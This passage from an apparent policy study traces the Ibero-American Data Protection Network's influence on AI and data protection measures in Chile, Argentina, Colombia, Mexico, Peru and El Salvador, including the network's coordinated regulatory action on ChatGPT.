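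The title of Article 8 bis suggests a European source. It is "Decisiones individuales automatizadas, incluida la elaboración de perfiles" (automated individual decisions, including profiling), the same as the title of the corresponding article in the GDPR's Spanish version. The omission of "solely" cannot come from the 2017 Standards, which include the word, or from the 2026 Standards, which came later. Chile had already passed a broader rule when the network adopted "exclusively or essentially" in 2026, so any influence on this point would have run from Chile to the network.

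### The Catholic University's critique

Amunátegui and two fellow academics at the Catholic University of Chile argued in December 2025 that the AI bill's basic design is wrong. They compare a general law on AI to a general law on electricity, arguing that the technology has so many uses that its dangers depend almost entirely on the context. A customer service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They would leave each use to the regulator and laws of its own sector.

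Second, they object to sorting systems by risk in advance, since the same general-purpose model can be used for both harmless and dangerous tasks. They would replace the four levels with common technical standards for building and training models. A company with a certificate of compliance would be presumed to have taken due care, and the courts would decide who pays when something goes wrong. They also repeat a complaint from the Chamber's hearings that the bill gives the agency broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget.

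According to the critique, Boric's Science Ministry answered that the bill requires no prior authorisation and that companies only have to show afterwards that they meet the rules for certain uses. This addresses the concern about waiting for permits, but not the cost of compliance or the agency's budget. The bill also partly addresses the chatbot example. The Chamber's text classifies uses by risk, so the same model could be high risk in an operating theatre and limited risk in a shop.

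The academics' alternative relies on the courts, which would leave many digital harms without a remedy. They partly acknowledge this weakness, noting that such harms are often spread over many people, each of whom loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A regulator can act on behalf of everyone affected. The academics' objection about money is harder to answer, because an agency that has yet to open would have to learn to enforce a new data protection law and a new AI law at almost the same time.

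Like the critique, Kast's substitute leaves penalties to sectoral laws and concentrates on the state. The government didn't necessarily take these ideas from the academics, since the minister had pointed to foreign models with a similar approach.

### Drafting without a data protection authority

No Chilean body could have the role that the ANPD had in drafting Brazil's bill. The closest equivalent was the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, had a limited role in supervising how public bodies use personal data, and represented Chile in the network. It took part in the Chamber's hearings. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, it warned that the bill might overlap with existing laws, did not adequately address transparency and explanations, and unnecessarily restricted systems already in use. The point about transparency fits the network's 2019 advice but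 is too general to be traced to it.

Chile's lack of a data protection authority helps to explain why its bill shows so little of the network's influence. But the bill's bans, high-risk duties and human oversight rules are much like Brazil's, and it chose a data protection agency as enforcer even though Chile had none to lobby for the role. This casts doubt on how much difference an authority makes. Two bills that both drew on European law are a small sample, but they suggest that the main features of European AI regulation could reach a Latin American parliament without help from a member of the network.

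The new agency could give the network a better way to influence Chilean rules. If Congress adopts the government's substitute, the agency will probably deal with AI mainly through the data protection law, which is the network's field. The agency will have to interpret "based on" in article 8 bis. It could use the test in the 2026 Standards, "exclusively or essentially", but that would narrow the right that Congress wrote.

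## Other countries' laws, strategies and regulators

A data protection authority can tell companies how to handle personal data in AI without an AI law, by publishing guidance or issuing instructions under the data protection law it already enforces. Argentina's and Colombia's authorities both did so in 2024. Both belong to the network, so their documents are the most likely in the region to show traces of its 2019 AI guidance. Such traces are less likely in Peru and El Salvador, because those countries put other bodies in charge of AI.

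### Argentina's guide to responsible AI

Argentina's Agency for Access to Public Information (AAIP), which sits on the network's executive committee, issued a preliminary version of its non-binding guide to responsible AI, the *Guía para entidades públicas y privadas en materia de Transparencia y Protección*, in June 2024. The guide offers advice on data protection and transparency at each stage of a system's design, testing, deployment and operation. A lender designing a credit model, for example, would start with an impact assessment that considers how likely and how serious each harm would be. The guide's examples of serious harm include losing a job and getting divorced. If the overall risk is high, the AAIP thinks the lender should probably drop the design and start again.

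The network appears in three places: a list of international forums the AAIP takes part in, the bibliography, and one paragraph of an annex on international standards. That paragraph describes both 2019 AI guidance documents, so the drafters clearly knew them, but they didn't cite the network to support any particular recommendation. According to a footnote, they based their data protection criteria on Argentina's data protection law of 2000, a 2023 bill to replace it, international good practice and the modernised Convention 108. The four stages come from the OECD, and the risk-scoring method comes from a guide that Argentina's and Uruguay's authorities published together in 2020.

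The AAIP wants organisations to tell users "de manera adecuada y oportuna" (properly and in good time) when a product uses AI. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a much more likely source for this sentence than the network, because the rest of the sentence closely follows the recommendation, as does the sentence before it, on the right to ask for an explanation. The network's longer 2019 text, *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos*, does use a similar phrase, "de forma adecuada y oportuna", in advice on the same subject.

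The guide's name for accountability, "responsabilidad proactiva y demostrada", may be a better example of the network's influence, since it combines the GDPR's Spanish term with the one the network uses. The AAIP links this principle to the 2023 bill, which the agency had drafted, according to *Regulatory Strategies and Priorities of Data Protection Authorities in Latin America* (Badillo and Imran, 2024). The agency could have picked up "demostrada" at the network's meetings, but it could equally have taken the word from Colombian law.

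In January 2019, five months before the Naucalpan meeting, the AAIP recognised a right to an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions that significantly harm a person, so it did not need the network's AI guidance on this point. The AAIP's text asks for express consent, as Argentine law does, while the network's text accepts tacit consent where national law allows it. Under tacit consent, a person who has seen a privacy notice and doesn't object is treated as having agreed.

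### The Ibero-American Observatory

The AAIP also supplies the network with research and draft texts. Marval's *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026), a note by an Argentine law firm, describes its part in the Ibero-American Observatory on Personal Data Protection, which compares the region's laws and identifies trends. The AAIP's head, Beatriz de Anchorena, presented the Observatory's recent findings at the network's May 2026 meeting. Together with the network and SEGIB, the Observatory was then preparing four texts:

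- a list of minimum elements for reforms of data protection law;
- a regional reference framework for the design, deployment and ethical oversight of AI systems;
- a protocol for responding to cyber incidents;
- recommendations on setting up and strengthening supervisory authorities and systems for auditing algorithms.

It is unclear whether the AI framework contributed to the 2026 AI Standards, which the AEPD announced six months later, or will be published separately. The list of minimum elements may be more useful to legislators, since a parliamentary committee could check a draft law against it line by line.

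De Anchorena also reported that the region's laws are converging. More of them now let people move their data between providers, require companies to report data breaches, protect children online and apply to companies abroad. The GDPR has all four features.

### Colombia's circular and its unnamed source

Colombia's data protection authority is the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), which also oversees competition and consumer protection. The SIC's *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a circular of 21 August 2024, contains ten instructions for organisations that use personal data in AI. The SIC issued them under its legal power to instruct the organisations it supervises, which gives them more force than the AAIP's advice.

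Under one of the stricter instructions, an organisation that is unsure what harm its processing could do must hold back or take precautions if the harm might be serious and irreversible. Another requires prior, express and informed authorisation to use personal data that anyone can see online, so a company would need Colombians' authorisation before training a hiring model on their public profiles. The SIC cites its November 2023 order to LinkedIn. As with Brazil's action against Meta, the national authority acted before the network did. The network's 2026 AI Standards also accept legal grounds other than consent.

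The circular does not mention the network. It takes its definitions of AI from the OECD and CONPES 3975, Colombia's 2019 policy on digital transformation and AI, and bases its instructions on Colombian statutes and court rulings. Colombia shows less of the network's influence than Argentina, judging by citations alone.

The circular's wording, however, suggests the network's influence. It requires an "estudio de impacto de privacidad" (privacy impact study) before the design of a high-risk system. The network's ten recommendations use the same term, whereas the GDPR's Spanish version uses "evaluación de impacto relativa a la protección de datos". The study must describe the processing, assess the specific risks to people's rights and set out measures against them. *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data*, a summary of the network's advice by the Peruvian lawyer Mejía, lists the same three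 parts. The GDPR has a fourth, on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which the circular covers in a separate instruction. Some of the circular's detail still comes from the GDPR, including a reference to the legitimate interests of other people whom the system might affect.

The SIC may have been repeating its own words. In *Innovation Sandbox in AI* (2021), an entry for an international award, it wrote that it had "led and contributed to" the drafting of documents such as the network's 2019 General Recommendations. The SIC had reason to overstate its role in an award entry, but the claim is plausible. Nelson Remolina Angarita, who later wrote SEGIB's preparatory study for the 2026 Standards, headed the SIC's data protection division when the network approved the Recommendations. The Recommendations also use "demonstrated accountability", a term already in Colombia's rules.

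The award entry was for a scheme that let companies test ways of building privacy into AI projects under the SIC's supervision. The SIC admitted that Colombia's 2012 data protection law did not include privacy by design and hoped the scheme would show why it should. The scheme's founding document, *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto*, linked to the network's General Recommendations. By 2024 the SIC was treating privacy by design as one way to meet the existing duty of demonstrated accountability, so it no longer had to wait for Congress to change the law.

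Of these cases, Colombia's wording matches the network's text most closely, and its authority, the SIC, helped to write that text. Most likely, Colombian ideas went into the text and came back with the approval of other authorities. That approval may have helped the SIC to justify the testing scheme, but the SIC would probably have held the same views without the network.

### The joint action on ChatGPT

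On 8 May 2023 the network announced a coordinated action on ChatGPT. It later described this, in Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos' *Presentación Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos*, as its first cooperation on legal compliance. DataGuidance's *RIPD announces coordinated action into ChatGPT* (2023) lists the authorities' concerns:

- the legal basis on which OpenAI processed personal data;
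- people's ability to exercise their rights;
- transfers of data to third parties without authorisation;
- weak age controls;
- doubtful security.

The network committed to monitoring the service and coordinating its members' work, and it advised users to read the privacy policy before entering personal data. Only a national authority could make binding demands.

Colombia's authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), followed up that month by opening an investigation into whether ChatGPT complied with Colombian data protection law, and in particular whether OpenAI had taken the measures required by the principle of demonstrated accountability (Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, 2023). The SIC described the investigation as part of work that the network was coordinating among 16 authorities. This is better evidence of the network's influence than anything in the drafting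 of Brazil's or Chile's AI bill, because the SIC was using its legal powers. The SIC might have acted anyway, though. Badillo and Imran note that it had already investigated Zoom, Facebook and Uber.

The idea of investigating ChatGPT came from Europe. Italy's authority temporarily blocked the service at the end of March. According to *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023), Spain's AEPD asked the EU's data protection authorities in early April to put ChatGPT on their joint agenda, and on 13 April it announced its own preliminary investigation. The network, whose secretariat the AEPD runs, acted less than four weeks later. The network again appears to have passed on European priorities, but the concern reached Colombia's regulator within weeks, when it might have taken years to pass through a parliament.

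It is unclear how many other Latin American authorities opened cases, what they asked OpenAI, or whether Colombia's investigation ended in an order. In countries whose authorities did nothing further, ChatGPT users got only the advice to read the privacy policy. The action shows that the network could get at least one authority to act as part of a common effort. We would need evidence of an order, a commitment or a change in the product to show that it changed how OpenAI treats Latin Americans' data.

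Jurisdiction is another obstacle because a company with no office in a country can argue that the country's data protection law does not apply to it. According to Marval, the 2026 Standards recommend that national laws cover foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the region or monitor their behaviour. If legislators follow this advice, a future joint action would have a stronger legal basis.

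### Mexico without INAI

Joint enforcement also depends on authorities that are able to act. Mexico's data protection authority was INAI, an autonomous institute that also handled transparency. A constitutional reform in December 2024 provided for its abolition, and it closed in March 2025. Its data protection powers passed to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government, part of the federal executive. If another ministry used software to cut off people's welfare payments, the investigator would now answer to the same president as that ministry.

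Badillo and Imran described INAI's plans in May 2024, when the institute still expected to influence new legislation. It wanted to provide technical support for updating Mexico's 2010 law on data held by private organisations, and its commissioners argued publicly that AI was one reason to update it. Congress replaced the law in March 2025 in the same package that closed INAI, leaving Mexico without an independent specialist authority to interpret the new law.

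Mexico's new law gives people a right to object to automated processing that evaluates them without human intervention and significantly affects them. The law lists what such processing might assess or predict, including work performance, health and reliability, and the same list appears in the network's 2017 Standards. But Mexico had already used the list in its January 2017 law on data held by public bodies, five months before the network approved the Standards. As with Colombia, the similarity is probably due more to the country's influence on the network than the reverse.

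The ministry could still take part in the network and apply its advice, but Mexico no longer has an autonomous authority that can press that advice on an unwilling government.

### Peru and El Salvador

Peru passed Law 31814, on promoting the use of AI, in July 2023 and issued detailed rules in September 2025. The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, in the prime minister's office, supervises their application, while the data protection authority belongs to the Ministry of Justice. The 2025 rules resemble the EU AI Act in prohibiting some uses of AI and setting duties for high-risk ones. The 2023 law lists privacy among its principles, but that could have come from almost any source on AI ethics, not just the Network.

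The network's advice reached Peruvian companies. Mejía, who worked at the consultancy EY Law, recommended privacy impact studies, privacy by design and data audits to AI developers, and credited the network. In the same magazine, Elsa Carrera listed the network's general recommendations and noted that Peru's data protection law used Spain's 1999 law as its reference. Peru passed its law in 2011, six years before the network published its 2017 Standards, so Spain influenced the law more directly than through the Standards. The law applies to every sector, as Mejía pointed out, so an AI developer that handles personal data must satisfy the data protection authority as well as the Secretariat.

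El Salvador's February 2025 law also aims mainly to promote AI. It created a National AI Agency under the presidency, while a separate body, the State Cybersecurity Agency, enforces the country's November 2024 data protection law. Both countries departed from the model in Brazil's PL 2338/2023 and Chile's original bill 16821-19, which give a data protection authority a leading role. As a result, data protection authorities, the network's natural allies, have less say over AI.

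### National AI strategies

A national AI strategy sets a government's priorities and often its spending, but usually creates no enforceable rights. If a strategy cited the network, that would show that officials knew its work, but would be little evidence of its influence on later laws. The strategies of Uruguay, Colombia, Chile and Brazil all came after June 2019, so their drafters could have used the network's 2019 AI guidance.

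Access Now's regional survey, *Reporte regional de políticas de regulación a la IA* (2024), gives a rough idea of which non-binding instruments compete with the network's for influence. Its chapter on such instruments has separate sections on the OECD's recommendation, UNESCO's recommendation and the Montevideo Declaration, a 2023 statement by Latin American AI researchers. The network has no section of its own, although the chapter includes a general section on other initiatives.

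In the table, "not checked" leaves the question open and is not a finding that the network had no influence.

| Country | Instrument | Supervisor or lead body | Trace of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | AAIP guide, 2024 | AAIP | Cited, but not for any particular recommendation |
| Colombia | SIC circular, 2024 | SIC | Not cited; shares wording with a text the SIC helped to draft |
| Mexico | Data protection law, 2025 | Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government | Shares wording with the 2017 Standards, but Mexico used it first |
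| Peru | AI law, 2023, and rules, 2025 | Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation | Not checked |
| El Salvador | AI law, 2025 | National AI Agency | Not checked |
| Uruguay | AI strategy, 2024 | Agesic, the digital government agency | Not checked |
| Colombia | CONPES 3975, 2019 | National Planning Department | Not checked |
| Chile | AI policy, 2021, updated 2024 | Ministry of Science | Not checked |
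| Brazil | AI strategy, 2021 | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation | Not checked |

Of the four countries with strategies in the table, Uruguay had the most direct channel for the network's advice. Its data protection authority operates within Agesic, the agency that led the work on the strategy, so an official could have passed on a recommendation without citing it. Brazil's authority was only a few months old when the government published its strategy in April 2021, and Chile had no data protection authority.
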